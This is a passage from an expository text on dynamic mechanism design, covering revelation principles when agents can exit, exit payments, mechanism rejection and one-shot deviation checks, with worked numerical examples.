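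In the best mechanism with confidential reports, what b gets in period 2 depends on both reports. If a has reported a low need, b gets 5.25 for reporting a low need and 8 for reporting a high one, so if he knew a's report, he would always report a high need. But if a has reported a high need, b gets a safe 6.25 for reporting a low need, and if he reports a high one, he gets a lottery that can leave him with nothing. Since b does not know what a reported, he is willing to report honestly.

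The mechanism has to prevent b from working out a's report from what he receives in period 1, so in that period it sometimes gives 1.75 to a and 8.25 to b whichever need a reports. When Townsend made a's report public instead, b lost his insurance after a report of low need and got 7.5 in period 2 whatever he reported.

The timing of advice matters as well as its content. *Information design in multistage games* (Makris and Renou, 2023) gives an example in which player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 then chooses L or R without seeing that choice. R always gives player 2 a payoff of 1, much like an outside option. L gives both a payoff of 2 if player 1 chose T, but if he chose B, it gives him 3 and player 2 nothing. Without a mediator, player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses R, and each gets 1. If player 2 could see the choice, player 1 would choose T, player 2 would choose L, and each would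 get 2.

A mediator that observes player 1's choice can raise player 1's payoff further. It picks T or B with equal probability and privately advises player 1 to choose it. It then advises player 2 to choose L if player 1 obeyed and R otherwise. When player 2 hears "L", his expected payoff from L is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, which is no worse than his payoff from R, so he obeys. Player 1 gets 2.5 on average. If he chose B after hearing "T", player 2 would hear "R" and player 1 would get 1 instead of 2.

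This works only because the mediator waits to see what player 1 does before it advises player 2. If it had to give both players complete plans at the start, it could not respond to disobedience, and B and R would be the only possible outcome. For the same reason, a mediator that deals with agents who can leave should give its advice period by period.

### Letting agents correct earlier lies

In the direct system, an agent reports each new signal once. If he has lied before, he may want to lie again. Suppose a supplier's cost has two parts, each either 0 or 4. He learns one part this month and the other next month. The principal will then pay him 6 to fill an order if his reported costs add up to no more than 6. The first part is 0, but he reports 4. The second part then turns out to be 4. If he reported it honestly, his reported costs would add up to 8 and he would lose an order worth 2 to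 him. So he reports 0, which makes his reported total equal his true cost of 4.

The direct mechanism can still be incentive compatible, because Sugaya and Wolitzky's definition requires honesty only from agents who have not lied before. But verifying this means comparing honesty with entire plans of lying, and the number of plans grows quickly. With two possible states per period, an agent who knows his first state has 8 possible reporting plans over two periods, 128 over three and 32,768 over four, not counting his decisions about leaving.

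Townsend's variant avoids this by letting agents report their whole history again. In his two-period model, each agent reports his current state in period 1, and both his old and new states in period 2. The supplier could then truthfully report costs of 0 and 4 in the second month and get the order. The mechanism may still take his first report into account, but he no longer has to lie again to be consistent with it.

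Townsend shows that reporting the truth is then optimal in period 2, whatever the agent said in period 1. He starts from an equilibrium in which each agent's strategy specifies a best message in period 2 for every combination of true states and earlier message, including messages the agent was not supposed to send. When the agent reports his true history, the mechanism can choose this best message for him. Without that report, it would choose the message best for someone whose first report was true.

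Once honesty in period 2 is established, testing honesty in period 1 only requires comparing the truth with a lie followed by honest behaviour, not with plans that combine several lies.

The longer reports do not make new outcomes possible. An honest agent reports the same first state both times, so a mechanism in which agents report that state only once can produce the same outcome. Sugaya and Wolitzky's results confirm this for games with hidden actions as well. However, longer reports require the mechanism to specify an outcome for many more combinations of reports. Townsend avoided this problem in his numerical examples by giving each agent only one private state, so nobody had anything to report again.

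Repeated reports are also unnecessary if an agent's past no longer affects his preferences once he knows his current state. In Doepke and Townsend's model, an agent who knows his current income faces the same prospects whether or not he lied about earlier income. Similarly, once the buyer knows that the good is worth 2 to him, his original type no longer matters. Even if he has falsely claimed to be L, he does best to report the value honestly and follow the advice to leave.

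## The revelation theorem when the principal sets exit payments

Zhang and Zhu's model has no mediator. The principal posts menus and prices, including a price for leaving, and the agents respond with actions rather than reports. Zhang and Zhu still obtain what they call a dynamic revelation principle. Their proof is much simpler than Forges's, mainly because it covers fewer mechanisms.

### Menus, payments and exit payments

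A finite number of agents interact over a finite number of periods. Each agent has a private state in every period. His next state depends on his current one, on what all the agents have done so far, and on a random shock that is independent of the other agents' shocks. One of Zhang and Zhu's examples is an insurer that sells businesses cover against cyberattacks, one season at a time. A business's state is its risk profile, which can change by chance, as when the business wins new customers, or because of past policies, as when a discount for security training leads it to train its staff.

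An agent's reward in each period depends on his own state and on everyone's actions. The principal adds a mechanism with three parts, which she fixes in advance:

- **The task policy σ** assigns an action σ(s, h) to each state s, where h is the public record of earlier actions. The agent's menu consists of all the actions that σ assigns to some state.
- **The payment rule ρ** determines what each agent who stays receives or owes. It depends on the record and on everyone's current actions.
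- **The exit payment φ(h)** goes to an agent who leaves. It depends only on the record.

Each period then has four steps:

1. The principal offers each agent a menu based on the record.
2. Each agent privately learns his state and decides whether to stay or leave for good.
3. The agents who stay choose actions from their menus.
4. The principal makes the payments, and the period's actions, departures and states become public.

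Because an agent leaves before he chooses from the current menu, his exit payment cannot depend on his current state. The principal would gain nothing by asking him to report that state as he leaves. He would name whichever state carried the highest exit payment, since he no longer cares what else she does with the answer. Tying the payment to what the other agents do that period would not help either. The agents are risk-neutral and their states are independent, so a departing agent would care only about the average payment, which does not depend on his state.

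An exit payment can depend on the agent's last report if that report also affects something else he cares about. *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) studies a single agent who reports his state and decides whether to stop in the same step. If he stops, he still receives that period's allocation, which depends on his report. He also receives two payments, one that depends on his reports and one that depends only on the date. The second lets the principal encourage or discourage stopping without knowing the agent's state, for example through an early termination fee.

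In a variant of the later model, the agents act before deciding whether to leave. The exit payment can therefore depend on the action an agent has just taken. If the agent followed the task policy, the principal can infer the agent's state from that action.

### Choosing an action instead of reporting a state

Picking σ(ŝ, h) from the menu has the same effect as reporting the state ŝ, so taking an action meant for another state amounts to lying about the state.

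*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) gives a one-period example. A seller lets a buyer choose any probability a of receiving an item, for a payment of a²/2. A buyer who values the item at v has an expected payoff of va − a²/2, which is largest at a = v. If he values it at 0.6, he buys a 60% chance for 0.18, and the seller can infer his value from his choice. She could get the same result by asking him to report v and giving him the item with probability v for a payment of v²/2.

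The buyer example from the previous section also fits Zhang and Zhu's form. The buyer can pay 6 with no refund, or pay 7 with the right to return the good for a refund of 6. These contracts are the two actions on his menu in period 1, the first meant for type H and the second for type L. In period 2, the record shows which contract he chose, so the refund is an exit payment, with φ = 0 after the first contract and φ = 6 after the second. The period 2 menu has one action, taking the good at no further charge. The buyer never has to report whether the good is worth 10 or 2 to him. He did report this value in the previous section's direct mechanism, but the report only determined the advice on whether to leave.

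There is also a problem with the formula for the value of staying, as the refundable contract shows. Zhang and Zhu define this value as the largest Gₜ(L), where L is the last period before the agent leaves. Taken literally, this means the agent compares only plans with a fixed leaving date. Under the refundable contract, type L can wait until he learns the good's value before deciding whether to return it, which gives him an expected payoff of zero. If he had to choose a fixed plan, he would reject the contract, because he would expect 6 − 7 = −1 from returning the good whatever its value and 4 − 7 = −3 from keeping it.

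The 2019 model avoids this problem by using a Bellman equation, in which the agent compares the payoff from stopping now with the expected value of being able to decide again next period. The revelation result holds with either formula because its proof applies the same formula to both the old and new mechanisms.

### The theorem and its proof

Zhang and Zhu call an equilibrium obedient if every agent's strategy is to take the action that σ assigns to his true state. Their Proposition 1 applies to any three-part mechanism (σ′, ρ′, φ′) that has a PBE, in which the agents choose actions by a strategy π′ and decide when to leave by a strategy τ′. For any such equilibrium, some three-part mechanism (σ, ρ, φ) has an obedient PBE that is worth the same to the principal, whether she wants revenue, welfare or something else.

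The first step of the proof is to construct the new mechanism. Let

σ(s, h) = π′(s, h)

for every state and record, and keep the old payments and exit payments. The new policy assigns to each state the action that an agent in that state was already choosing.

Suppose a streaming firm designs a basic plan for light viewers, a standard plan for moderate viewers and a premium plan for heavy viewers, but in equilibrium heavy viewers choose the standard plan, moderate viewers choose the basic plan and light viewers cancel. The new task policy assigns the standard plan to heavy viewers and the basic plan to moderate viewers. It must also specify an action for light viewers, so it uses whatever π′ prescribes for them if they stay, for example the basic plan. The premium plan is dropped from the menu, and the other plans keep their prices.

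The second step is to compare outcomes. If the agents obey σ and leave in the same situations as before, they take the same actions in every state. These actions produce the same record, probabilities for the next states, and payments, so the principal's value is also the same.

The third step is to check that nobody wants to deviate. Let W(a) be the most that an agent with a given state and record can expect if he stays, takes action a now, and then continues in the best way available to him, which may include leaving later. In the old equilibrium:

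- If he stays, W(π′(s, h)) is at least φ(h) and at least W(a) for every action a on the old menu.
- If he leaves, φ(h) is at least W(a) for every action a on the old menu.

The agent could only choose from the old menu, so every action on the new menu was also on the old one. Later menus may be smaller too, but they still contain the actions that were best for him, so W(a) is the same for every remaining action. So both conditions hold for the new menu. These conditions cover joint deviations because W(a) includes the option of taking an action meant for another state today and leaving next month.

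The agents' forecasts of when the others will leave also stay correct, because nobody's leaving strategy has changed.

In Zhang and Zhu's model, obedience is optimal even for an agent who has disobeyed before. *Fair Allocation in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2024) points out that this is more than the usual dynamic revelation principle requires. An agent's prospects depend only on his current state and the public record, so if he took an action meant for another state last month, he now faces the same choice as an agent with the same current state and record who obeyed.

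### What the construction leaves out

The new mechanism builds the agents' choice of actions into the task policy, but the agents still decide whether to leave. The proof sets τ = τ′. The principal no longer has to consider mechanisms in which agents take actions meant for other states, but she still has to work out who will leave. Zhang and Zhu point out that she cannot choose the pattern of departures directly, since it results from the mechanism as a whole. In much of the rest of their paper, they look for exit payments that make the intended agents leave.

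The theorem covers only pure strategies, in which an agent always takes the same action in the same situation. The task policy assigns one action to each state, so it cannot reproduce the behaviour of an agent who randomises. In Forges's proof, by contrast, the mediator can randomise on the agent's behalf.

The principal also cannot keep past events secret. In one of the previous section's examples, suitable advice made an agent stay 80% of the time, compared with 50% if he knew whether the case was good or bad. In Zhang and Zhu's model, everyone would know the case if it were another agent's state in an earlier period. No mechanism in their class could then produce the 80% outcome, so the theorem does not have to reproduce it.

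The most important limit is that the original mechanism must already have the three-part form, in which agents can communicate only through their actions. Suppose the buyer's only action in period 1 is to sign up, so H and L cannot identify themselves by choosing different contracts. Both types then pay the same fee and leave the same record, so they must also get the same refund.

For a refund r between 2 and 10, type L will pay a fee of up to 2.5 + 0.75r. At that fee, the seller keeps an average of 2.5 from L and 2.5 + 0.5r from H after refunds. She therefore does best with r = 10, which earns her (2.5 + 7.5)/2 = 5. If she could ask the buyer for his type before he signed, she could use the two contracts that earn 5.25. The theorem compares three-part mechanisms only with each other, so it does not show that the seller can earn as much without asking.

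The principal could earn even more if her payments could depend on past states, which become public after each period in this model. She could charge type H 8 and type L 4, with no refunds, and later fine any H who had claimed to be L. This would earn her 6 on average, as much as if she had known the type from the start. The three-part form rules this out because payments and exit payments depend only on actions.

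A revelation result for arbitrary communication has to start from a wider class of mechanisms. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* does this for a single agent with an infinite horizon who cares about his long-run average payoff. The original mechanism can use any set of messages, base its terms on earlier messages, and choose allocations at random. The paper shows that the designer loses nothing by using a direct mechanism in which the agent reports his type truthfully each period.

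### When menus can replace reports

Menus did worse than reports in the example with the single sign-up action because H and L took the same action but needed different terms later. Zuo proves that this problem does not arise in a model where the buyer's value never changes.

A seller offers one item in each of T rounds to a single buyer, who knows from the start what an item is worth to him. Only the buyer discounts later rounds. In a menu mechanism, the seller posts a list of probabilities of receiving the item in each round, each with a payment, and the list can depend on the buyer's earlier choices. In a direct mechanism, the buyer reports his value once, and the report fixes a probability and a payment for every round. The buyer can drop out before any round, which ends the interaction without an exit payment.

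The right to drop out keeps the problem meaningful by preventing the seller from earning unlimited amounts on loans to the buyer. Suppose the buyer gives each round half the weight of the one before. If he could not leave, he would accept a dollar in round 1 in return for repaying a little under $512 in round 10, and the repayment he would accept grows without limit as rounds are added. If he can drop out, he would take the dollar and leave without repaying.

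Zuo requires a direct mechanism to satisfy

U₁:T(v; v) ≥ U₁:t(v̂; v)

for every true value v, every report v̂ and every round t. The left side is the buyer's discounted payoff from reporting honestly and staying to the end. The right side is his payoff from reporting v̂ and leaving after round t, where t = 0 means that he never starts. This single condition covers honesty, participation and joint deviations.

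The usual argument turns any menu mechanism into a direct one that prescribes what a buyer with the reported value would have chosen from the menus. Reporting v̂ and leaving after round t then amounts to copying the choices of a buyer with value v̂ for t rounds and buying nothing afterwards.

The reverse conversion is harder because the direct mechanism can charge two buyers different prices for the same allocation, while a menu cannot. Suppose there are two rounds, and the buyer gives the second half the weight of the first. Each item is worth either 4 or 10 to him. A direct mechanism has these terms:

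| Reported value | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Item for 4 | No item, no payment |
| 10 | Item for 6 | Item for 6 |

A buyer with value 10 gets 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 by reporting honestly, the same as he would get by reporting 4. A buyer with value 4 gets zero by reporting honestly and would lose by reporting 10. Both are therefore willing to report honestly and stay.

To replace the reports with menus, the seller charges everyone the lower price of 4 in round 1. The buyer with value 10 therefore pays 2 less in that round. To offset this, she has to add 4 to his price in round 2, because he gives that round half the weight. The prices are then 4 in round 1 and 10 in round 2. The buyer with value 10 still gets 6 in total, but he now pays 14 instead of 12. The buyer with value 4 still buys only in round 1.

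Zuo applies this step round by round to everyone who has the same history and the same current allocation. The lower price does not create a profitable plan to leave early, because a buyer could already have obtained it by reporting the value assigned that price and then leaving. In the last round the prices are already equal, since otherwise the buyer charged the higher price would have reported the other value. The seller therefore earns at least as much revenue from the menus as from the direct mechanism for every value.

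The revenue guarantee depends on an indifferent buyer choosing what the seller prefers. In the example, the buyer gains nothing from buying at 10 in round 2. If he declined, the seller would earn only 4.

The equivalence allows Zuo to prove a limit for direct mechanisms and apply it to menus. A seller who knew the buyer's value could charge it in every round, and her regret is the amount by which her actual revenue falls short of this. If the value can be either low or high, then for at least one of the two her regret must be at least

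T_γ × low × (high − low) / high,

where T_γ is the sum of the buyer's weights on the rounds. The limit comes from a trade-off. If she sells to the low-value buyer in more rounds, she loses fewer sales, but she must leave the high-value buyer a larger gain to keep him honest. In the example, T_γ is 1.5 and the limit is 3.6. The menus above have a regret of 4 if the value is 4, and 6 if it is 10.

Postponing payments fails if the buyer's value can change. In the best menu for the earlier buyer, H pays a fee of 8 in advance, while L effectively pays no fee and can buy the good later for 10. To give both the same terms in period 1, the seller would have to drop H's fee and charge him 8 on delivery. But if the good turned out to be worth 2 to him, he would leave without paying. Zuo leaves open whether menus and reports remain equivalent with several buyers or with private information that a single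 number cannot describe.

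## When an exit can be replaced by staying with the outside option

Even if nobody lies, the principal has to work out who will leave and when. If three agents can each quit for good at the start of any of 12 months, or stay to the end, there are 13³ = 2,197 possible patterns of departure, and which one occurs usually depends on the agents' states. Many models avoid this problem by assuming that everyone stays. The usual justification is that a mechanism in which some agents leave can be converted into one in which nobody does. Whenever an agent would have left, the new mechanism keeps him and, from then until the end, gives him exactly what he would have got by leaving.

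Take the buyer who pays 7 for a good and can return it for a refund of 6. The direct mechanism advised him to leave if the good turned out to be worth only 2 to him. The seller could instead keep him in the mechanism, withhold the good and pay him 6. He gets 6 either way, so he is willing to stay. A buyer who values the good at 10 still has no reason to claim that it is worth 2, because he would get only the 6 he could already get by returning the good.

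### An agent who can refuse and come back

*Calibrated Mechanism Design* gives a full proof for a single agent who can refuse to take part in one period and return in the next. The principal may know something that he does not, such as how strong demand is, and her terms can depend on it. In each of infinitely many periods, the agent learns his new state, which always comes from the same distribution, and decides whether to take part. The proof starts from any mechanism and a best strategy for the agent, and has three steps:

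1. The principal asks the agent for his state and simulates his old strategy, as in Forges's proof, but the simulation now includes his refusals. When it produces one, she gives him the outside option for that period.
2. Again as in Forges's proof, the agent could have copied any deviation under the old rules, with the same expected payoff in each period. He therefore does best to take part and report honestly throughout.
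3. The principal adds the paper's rule that one actual refusal brings the outside option for good. This cannot tempt him to refuse, because he could already have secured the same result by refusing forever.

A simulated refusal therefore lasts only one period, while a real one is permanent. Suppose a buyer values a weekly delivery at 10 or 2 with equal probability, and the price is 6. Under the old rules, he refuses the delivery in the weeks when it is worth 2. Under the new rules, he reports a value of 2 in those weeks, and the seller delivers and charges nothing. His average payoff is 2 per week in both cases.

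The threat of permanent exclusion can also get the seller better terms. If the buyer could skip weeks freely, the seller would do best to charge 10 and sell half the time, earning 5 a week on average. If one refusal ends the deliveries for good, she can charge 6 every week. The buyer loses 4 in a bad week and gains 4 in a good one, so he breaks even on average.

This price relies on the paper's assumption that the agent cares only about his long-run average payoff, so no single week's loss matters to him. A buyer who gives each week nine tenths of the weight of the one before would refuse in a bad week at a price of 6. He would stay at prices up to 5.60, where his loss of 3.60 this week equals the discounted value of his expected gains later. Replacing refusals would also work for an agent who discounts, because it preserves expected payoffs in each period.

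The paper also proves a one-period version with several agents. The original mechanism can have different rules for each possible group of participants. The new mechanism collects every agent's report, determines who would have refused to participate in the original, gives those agents their outside options, and applies the smaller group's rules to the others. Each agent cares only about his own allocation, and there is no later period in which the others could react to a refusal.

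In both versions, the outside option is one of the allocations that the principal can choose, and her payoff depends on the allocation, whether or not the agent refused it. More generally, the replacement works under four conditions:

- The principal can give the agent what he would have got outside, whatever his state.
- This costs her no more than letting him go.
- The other agents learn the same things as they would have learned from his departure.
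- Everyone's later states and opportunities develop as if he had left.

### Delivering the outside option and paying for it

A buyer's outside option is usually to get nothing and pay nothing, which a seller can provide for free. A worker's outside option may be another job that pays, say, 5. The firm cannot give him that job, but it can pay him 5 to stay idle. He is then as well off as if he had left, but the firm is 5 worse off.

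Paying him to be idle may not even be the cheapest way to keep him. Suppose his work is worth 9 or 3 to the firm with equal probability, and only he knows which. The firm can offer a wage of 5 and advise him to leave if his work is worth 3. He earns 5 whether he stays or leaves, so he is willing to follow the advice, and the firm makes a profit of 4 half the time, or 2 on average. If it instead paid him 5 to stay idle in the bad case, it would lose 0.5 on average. If he must always participate, the firm does best by employing him in both cases, which brings an average profit of (4 − 2)/2 = 1, half of what it makes when it can advise him to leave.

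The firm could avoid the cost by putting him on unpaid leave while he works elsewhere, but he would then be an employee in name only.

Cash is also a poor substitute when only the agent knows what his outside option is worth. Suppose some workers could earn 5 elsewhere and others 8. If they leave, each gets his own outside wage. If the firm instead pays them to stay idle, it has to offer 8 to anyone who claims the better option, and the workers who could earn only 5 will claim it too. The argument that nobody gains by imitating an agent who leaves no longer applies, because the imitator gets more than he would by leaving. *Participation constraints in adverse selection models* (Jullien, 2000) studies contracts for agents whose outside options depend on their types, and finds that the best contract may exclude types in the middle of the range from trade.

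### What the others learn from a refusal

Agents sometimes continue to deal with each other after an agreement fails. Firms that cannot form a cartel compete, and parties that cannot settle go to court. The value of refusing an agreement depends on how the others will play this default game, and therefore on what they believe. *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* (Celik and Peters, 2011) shows that a principal may then need some agents to refuse.

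In their example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 0.7, which everyone knows. Firm 2's unit cost is 0.65 or 1 with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. A third party proposes a cartel agreement. The firms accept or reject it simultaneously, and if either rejects it, both learn who did and then compete by choosing their outputs.

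A high-cost firm 2 produces nothing when they compete. If firm 1 thinks that firm 2 has low costs with probability β, firm 1's expected profit from competition is

π(β) = ((0.6 − 0.35β) / (4 − β))².

Firm 1's expected profit is 0.014745 if it competes at the initial belief of one half, without learning firm 2's cost. If it learned that cost before competing, it would earn 0.0225 against a high-cost rival and 0.006944 against a low-cost one, or 0.014722 on average. Its expected profit falls because firm 2 knows that firm 1 has learned its cost. A low-cost firm 2 then produces 0.133 instead of 0.114, since it expects firm 1 to produce less.

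The proposed agreement has firm 1 produce nothing. Firm 2 produces 0.175, which is the monopoly output for a low-cost firm, and pays firm 1 a fee of 0.006944. There is a PBE in which firm 1 accepts, a low-cost firm 2 accepts and a high-cost firm 2 rejects:

- A low-cost firm 2 earns 0.0237 by accepting. If it rejected, firm 1 would take it for a high-cost firm and produce more, and firm 2 would earn only 0.01.
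- A high-cost firm 2 would have to sell below cost under the agreement, so it rejects. Firm 1 then has the market to itself and earns 0.0225.
- Firm 1 expects 0.014722 whether it accepts or rejects, because firm 2's decision reveals its cost in either case.

Firm 2's rejection cannot be replaced without changing the outcome. A direct mechanism could ask firm 2 for its cost, apply the agreement if the cost is low, and otherwise have firm 1 produce its monopoly output while firm 2 produces nothing. If both firms accepted this mechanism, the outcome would be the same as before. But firm 2 now accepts whatever its cost, so firm 1 learns nothing about that cost from the acceptance. Firm 1 can reject the mechanism, compete without knowing firm 2's cost and earn 0.014745, which is more than the 0.014722 it would get by accepting. Any mechanism that both firms always accept must therefore give firm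 1 at least 0.014745.

The example proves that the replacement can fail, though the difference in this market is only about 0.15%. The principal can increase the difference slightly by having firm 2 reveal its cost only partially. If a high-cost firm 2 accepts a quarter of the time, firm 1's expected profit from rejecting falls to 0.014688. Celik and Peters prove that no mechanism can reduce it further.

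The general bound comes from plotting an agent's payoff in the default game against his beliefs about the others. Refusals can spread these beliefs out, but their average must equal the initial belief. The agent's expected payoff therefore cannot fall below the highest convex curve that lies on or under the plot. If that curve meets the plot at the initial belief, whatever the others believe about the agent, their refusals cannot weaken his position and full participation loses nothing. In the example, this happens when firm 1 initially assigns low costs a probability of at least 0.8.

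Celik and Peters note that even if agents cannot see who refused, they still learn something from seeing whether the agreement took effect, so some outcomes still require refusals.

### Restoring full participation

Later work includes other ways to produce the information that a refusal would have revealed. In Correia-da-Silva's *Self-rejecting mechanisms* (2020), a mediator rejects the agreement with a small probability that depends on the agents' reports. Nobody can distinguish this from a refusal by an agent, so the mediator can influence what the agents believe after a disagreement. Because the agreement sometimes fails even when everyone accepts it, the method only approximates the intended outcome.

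Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, point out that the method fails if an agent can prove that he was the one who refused. They restore full participation when refusals are public by adding a device that stores information. Each agent privately reports his type to the device before deciding whether to accept. The device publishes a possibly garbled version of these reports if someone refuses, and nothing if everyone accepts.

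To replace an equilibrium in which agents may refuse a mechanism, the first step is to combine all the equilibrium's outcomes, including those of the default game, into a single new mechanism. A device then draws a signal for each agent, equal to 1 with the probability that an agent of his reported type would have refused in the old equilibrium. An agent who refuses the new mechanism sees these signals and learns what the others' decisions would have told him in the old equilibrium, so he gains nothing by refusing. The others ignore the signal about the agent who refused, because he may also have lied to the device about his type.

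In the cartel example, the device would publish whether firm 2 would have rejected the old agreement. Firm 1 then expects a payoff of 0.014722 from refusing, so it accepts. The device could lower this payoff to 0.014688 by garbling the signal. Nothing is published when both firms accept, so firm 2 has no reason to lie to the device, but it also gains nothing by telling the truth.

Firm 1 would be better off if it could commit to ignoring the announcement, but that promise would not be credible. If firm 2 believed it and produced its usual 0.114 when its costs were low, firm 1 could earn 0.0156 on average by secretly reading the announcement and adjusting its output. Balzer and Schneider therefore assume that agents cannot commit to ignoring public information. They suggest that lawyers or journalists could serve as the device by releasing information only if talks fail.

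Their result also requires that the new mechanism can reproduce the default game's outcomes and apply different rules to different reports. Their earlier study of industry standards allowed only mechanisms that offered fixed shares. In that setting, publishing information made full participation possible in more cases but could not guarantee it.

In Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, agents instead reveal information through the contracts they propose. Balzer and Schneider object that agents reveal this information even in equilibrium, which can make it harder to keep them honest. Their own device publishes information only after a refusal, which never happens in equilibrium.

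### When an absent agent differs from an idle one

The replacement can also fail when everyone already knows the agents' states. Suppose the law requires two thirds of a cooperative's members to approve any investment. With nine members, six must agree. If three members leave, only four of the remaining six must agree. If the three stay but abstain, the cooperative still needs six votes, so any one of the other six can block the investment. Keeping the three as idle members would therefore change the others' behaviour, even if the three were as well off as they would be outside.

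In Zhang and Zhu's model, an agent's next state can depend on which other agents are still present as well as on what they do. This dependence is part of the base game, so the principal cannot change it. To replace a departure, she would need an action that affects the remaining agents in the same way as an absence, and the model does not guarantee that one exists.

Temporary exits can change the agent. A worker who spends a year at another firm may return with new skills, while one who spends the year idle on full pay may lose some of his. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* avoids this complication because the agent's next state does not depend on what he has done before.

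### Advising agents to leave

When one of the four conditions fails, the principal may be unable to achieve every outcome with full participation. The weaker claim that Forges proved for Nash equilibrium does not need these conditions, because her direct mechanisms can advise agents to leave. The agents who would have left still do, so the principal saves the same wages, the others see the same departures, and later states develop as before.

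The firm in the worker example can therefore keep its average profit of 2 by advising him to leave when his work is worth only 3. In the cartel example, a mediator can ask firm 2 for its cost and advise it to reject the agreement if the cost is high. Firm 1 sees the rejection and draws the same conclusion as before. Whether advice also works under PBE depends partly on what the others believe after an unexpected departure.

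If a mechanism advises an agent to leave, he must not gain by staying, even for a short time. Mechanisms with full participation do not need this constraint. It can limit what the principal offers the agents she wants to keep. For example, if the firm raised its wage to 6 for everyone who stayed, the worker would ignore the advice to leave and claim that his work was worth 9.

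## Honest reporting by an agent who can also quit

When agents can quit, a mechanism has to deter them from lying, from leaving when the principal wants them to stay, and from staying when she wants them to leave. It also has to deter joint deviations, in which an agent lies and later leaves. A principal who checks lies and departures separately can miss these, because an agent may gain nothing by lying and then staying, or by reporting honestly and then leaving, but still gain by lying and then leaving.

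### Lying now and cancelling later

In the buyer example, the good is worth 8 on average to type H, who pays 6 with no refund. It is worth 4 on average to type L, who pays 7 and can return it for a refund of 6. The seller earns 6 from H and an average of 2.5 from L, or 4.25 overall.

Suppose she wants to raise the first fee. H never cancels under his own contract, so she assumes that he would not cancel under L's contract either. She then reasons as follows:

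1. If H took the refundable contract and always kept the good, he would expect 8 − 7 = 1.
2. An honest H expects 8 minus the first fee, so he should accept a fee of up to 7.
3. At that fee, L would expect 4 − 7 = −3 from H's contract, so he stays with the refundable one, which gives him zero.
4. She should therefore earn 7 from H and 2.5 from L, or 4.75 on average.

But an H who holds the refundable contract would return a good worth 2 to get 6 back. That contract is still worth 2 to him, while the contract meant for him is now worth only 1. He therefore takes the refundable contract and returns the good a quarter of the time, so the seller earns 7 − ¼ × 6 = 5.5 from him. Her average revenue is (5.5 + 2.5)/2 = 4.0, less than before she raised the fee.

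She left out the value of the right to cancel, which is ¼ × (6 − 2) = 1 for H. With this refundable contract on offer, 6 was already the highest fee that H would pay.

One might expect a smaller refund to solve the problem, but it makes things worse. Let the refund be r, between 2 and 10, and let L's fee be 2.5 + 0.75r, which leaves L with nothing. H would then expect

7.5 + 0.25r − (2.5 + 0.75r) = 5 − 0.5r

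from L's contract. For every extra dollar of refund, the seller can raise the fee by 75 cents, and H would collect that dollar only a quarter of the time. A generous refund with a high fee therefore puts H off. At r = 10 he gains nothing by lying, the seller can charge him 8, and the menu is the best one from before, with a revenue of 5.25.

### The gain from staying

To avoid the seller's mistake, the principal can work backwards from the last period. Let Vₜ(s, h) be the most that an agent with state s and public record h can expect from period t on. If he leaves, he gets the exit payment φₜ(h). If he stays, he chooses an action a, which amounts to making a report. He then receives the current payoff zₜ and enters the next period with a new state s′ and record h′. So

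Vₜ(s, h) = max{ φₜ(h), maxₐ E[zₜ(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, h′)] },

with nothing left to gain after the last period. In their one-agent paper, Zhang and Zhu use a recursion of this kind.

After the refundable contract, V₂ is 10 if the good is worth 10 and 6 if it is worth 2. The seller who raised her fee had in effect used 2 instead of 6 for the second value.

The gain from staying is the difference between the two terms in the recursion:

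Zₜ(s, h) = maxₐ E[zₜ(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, h′)] − φₜ(h).

Zhang and Zhu call it the "on-rent", although in the later paper they calculate it from plans with fixed leaving dates. An agent stays if the on-rent is positive and leaves if it is negative. If it is zero, he is indifferent, and Zhang and Zhu assume he does what the principal prefers. For each record, the possible states therefore divide into those in which he stays, those in which he leaves and those in which he is indifferent.

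The conditions in the proof of Zhang and Zhu's revelation theorem, restated using Z, are that Z is at least zero wherever the principal wants an agent to stay and at most zero wherever she wants him to leave. An agent who stays must also have no better action than the intended one. As before, joint deviations need no separate condition.

The prospect of later exit payments can also make agents stay when the principal wants them to quit. Suppose a firm offers severance pay in each of two months to employees who dislike their jobs. At the start of each month, an employee privately learns his state s, which is uniform between 0 and 10 and independent of the previous month's state. Working that month is worth s − 4 to him. The firm wants everyone with a state below 6 to leave.

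In the second month, an employee with s = 6 gains 2 by staying, so the firm sets the severance payment at 2. Before he learns his state that month, an employee who is still there expects E[max(2, s − 4)] = 2.8. Staying in the first month is therefore worth s − 4 + 2.8 = s − 1.2, and the first month's severance payment must be 4.8 for s = 6 to be the cutoff.

Suppose the firm instead assumes that anyone who stays for the first month will also stay for the second. It then values the second month at E[s − 4] = 1 and offers only 3 in the first. Employees with states between 4.2 and 6, who make up 18% of the workforce, then stay even though the firm wanted them to leave.

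### Checking one deviation at a time

An agent can lie in one period, tell the truth in the next and lie again later, depending on what he learns. The principal does not have to check all such plans, because of the one-shot deviation principle. In a game with finitely many periods, a strategy is optimal from every point onward if the agent can never gain by deviating from it once and then returning to it.

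In any plan with several deviations, the agent follows the original strategy after the last one. The last one is therefore a single deviation and does not benefit the agent, so removing it leaves the agent at least as well off. The previous deviation is then the last one, and the same argument applies until only the original strategy is left.

If an agent's future depends only on his current state and past reports, the principle reduces the 32,768 reporting plans in the earlier four-period example to 29 comparisons between telling the truth and lying once. Each combination of current state and past reports requires one comparison.

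The argument requires the original strategy to cover situations that arise only after a deviation, and to be optimal in them. The seller in the buyer example overlooked this. She should have compared honesty with the single deviation in which H takes L's contract and then does what is best for someone who holds it, which includes returning a good worth 2. She would have seen that H expects a payoff of 2 from lying.

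Past lies cause no such difficulty in Zhang and Zhu's models, because an agent's prospects do not depend on his past true states. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2008), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, likewise find that checking single deviations is enough when both the agent's states and his payoffs have this property. The supplier with a two-part cost lacked this property, because his first cost still mattered in the second month.

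Hidden actions cause a similar problem. Kwon (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Moral Hazard*, points out that the one-shot principle still holds, but that the principal can use it only if she knows what agents would do after a deviation she did not see.

Suppose a developer is meant to work hard for two months, at a cost of 3 per month, and gets a bonus of 10 if the product succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if he works hard in both months, 0.5 if he works hard in only one, and 0.4 if he works hard in neither.

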